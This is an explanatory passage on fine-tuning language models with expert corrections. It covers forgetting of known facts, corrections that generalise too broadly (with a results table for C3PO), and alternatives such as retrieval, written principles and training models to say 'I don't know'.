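Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer but fairly small models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other previously known facts. In the main example, accuracy on this test peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall when the training data contained only known facts.

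They reduced the loss with self-distillation. The model first trains briefly on known facts, and the researchers keep a frozen copy of it. They then train it on all the facts with this loss:

loss = usual SFT loss + λ × difference from the frozen copy's predictions

The second term discourages changes that the new facts don't require, and λ sets its strength. With this term, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before.

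The researchers also tried updating only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the format of the questions and kept its old facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. Updating only these layers might be useful to a developer who wants an expert's corrections to change only how the model presents its answers.

Similar names seem to cause much of the forgetting. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes instead of names, there was almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Many drugs have similar names, so corrections about an obscure drug might damage answers about common ones. This is speculation, but a developer can easily check it by testing the model on common drugs before and after training.

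Learning new facts can also make a model more likely to give them in irrelevant contexts, according to research cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). *PRISM* (2026) attributes such errors partly to SFT treating each word of the target answer as the only right one, which can push a model to repeat confidently what it has not learned reliably. Some methods therefore spread the target probability over several words, and others leave out examples that are too unfamiliar to the model.

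### Corrections that spread too far

A model can apply an expert's manner of answering too broadly. A paediatrician might correct advice about a feverish six-week-old with the comment "tell the parent to seek medical attention the same day". A model that applies this to every child with a temperature would send many otherwise healthy six-year-olds to the doctor unnecessarily.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured this problem with 100 comments that applied only in some situations, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss. They had a small model learn from each comment in several ways, then compared its answers before and after. The first score in the table shows how much better the model followed the comment where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second shows how much its answers changed where the comment did not apply, so lower is better.

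| Method | Where the comment applies | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Comment added to every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on original and revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In C3PO, the researchers' own method, GPT-4 first writes some prompts to which the comment applies and others that look similar but to which it does not. The model revises its answers to the relevant prompts, and the researchers use DPO to train it to prefer the revised versions. At the same time, they use SFT to train it to keep its original answers to the similar prompts and to a set of unrelated ones.

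The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second counts changes in either direction and so includes some random variation. GPT-4 also did most of the scoring, and most of the comments concerned style or format. But the differences between methods are large, and the central idea is easy to copy. When the paediatrician corrects the answer about the baby, she can also write a similar question where the original advice would be fine, such as one about a cheerful six-year-old with a mild fever. This takes her a minute or two and gives the model an example of where the correction doesn't apply.

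### Ways to cope without an expert

When a language has little training data, developers usually substitute translated answers. *BYOL* (2026) uses answers by native speakers where they exist and translates the rest from larger languages, but translated answers can sound unnatural. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) tested an alternative for Norwegian, which has about five million speakers. It used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own answers, with no Norwegian instruction data. Native speakers preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on translated data in 67.5% of comparisons. The method requires a model that already writes the language well, which many smaller languages lack. It also improves fluency without adding knowledge of specialist topics such as Norwegian tenancy law.

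Written principles can cover topics that no expert has reviewed. Stephan and colleagues describe an earlier method, Constitutional AI, in which a model generates its own training data from general rules that people have written. For example, a rule could be to ask where the user lives before giving legal advice. Experts from many fields can help write the rules. Because the rules concern how to answer, they carry over fairly well to topics the experts haven't reviewed. But a rule can't supply a missing fact, and developers should test each rule on questions where it doesn't apply.

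In **retrieval**, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from a text instead of from memory. This is probably the best option for new events and for facts that the model never gets right. It avoids the damage from training on new facts, and when a guideline changes, the developer can replace one document instead of retraining the model. Experts can then spend their time teaching the model to choose, quote and compare sources, which should help on almost any topic.

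Retrieval also makes review easier for people outside the field. A non-specialist can check that a quotation appears in the source but may not notice that the source is outdated or applies to a different group of patients. Retrieval helps much less when nobody has written a reliable document on the topic.

**Experts from neighbouring fields** can often correct answers well, but a developer should test them before relying on them. Suppose a specialist in the rare metabolic disease has only ten hours to spare. At 15 minutes each, she could plant errors in 40 sound answers, and the developer could check how many of the errors several paediatricians find. If they find most of them and rarely introduce errors into correct answers, they can review the rest. If they miss errors because they lack the knowledge, the developer at least learns this before paying them to review the rest.

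The last resort is to train the model to say "I don't know." Supervised fine-tuning can discourage this, because nearly every training example gives an answer. A developer could add questions that the model reliably gets wrong, with "I don't know" as the target response. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about rare diseases and gets 400 wrong. After this training, it declines 300 of those 400, but also 100 of the 600 it would have got right. The share of its answers that are wrong falls from 40% to 17%. Losing those 100 correct answers is worthwhile for a subject like drug doses, where errors can be dangerous, but not for film trivia.

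The developer needs correct answers to find out which questions the model gets wrong, and may not have them for a topic without experts. Checking whether the model's answers agree with each other is a poor substitute because it misses confident errors. Training could also teach the model to be evasive, as InstructGPT was when asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. It is better to train the model to give the part of the answer it can support, state what is missing and name the kind of specialist who would know.
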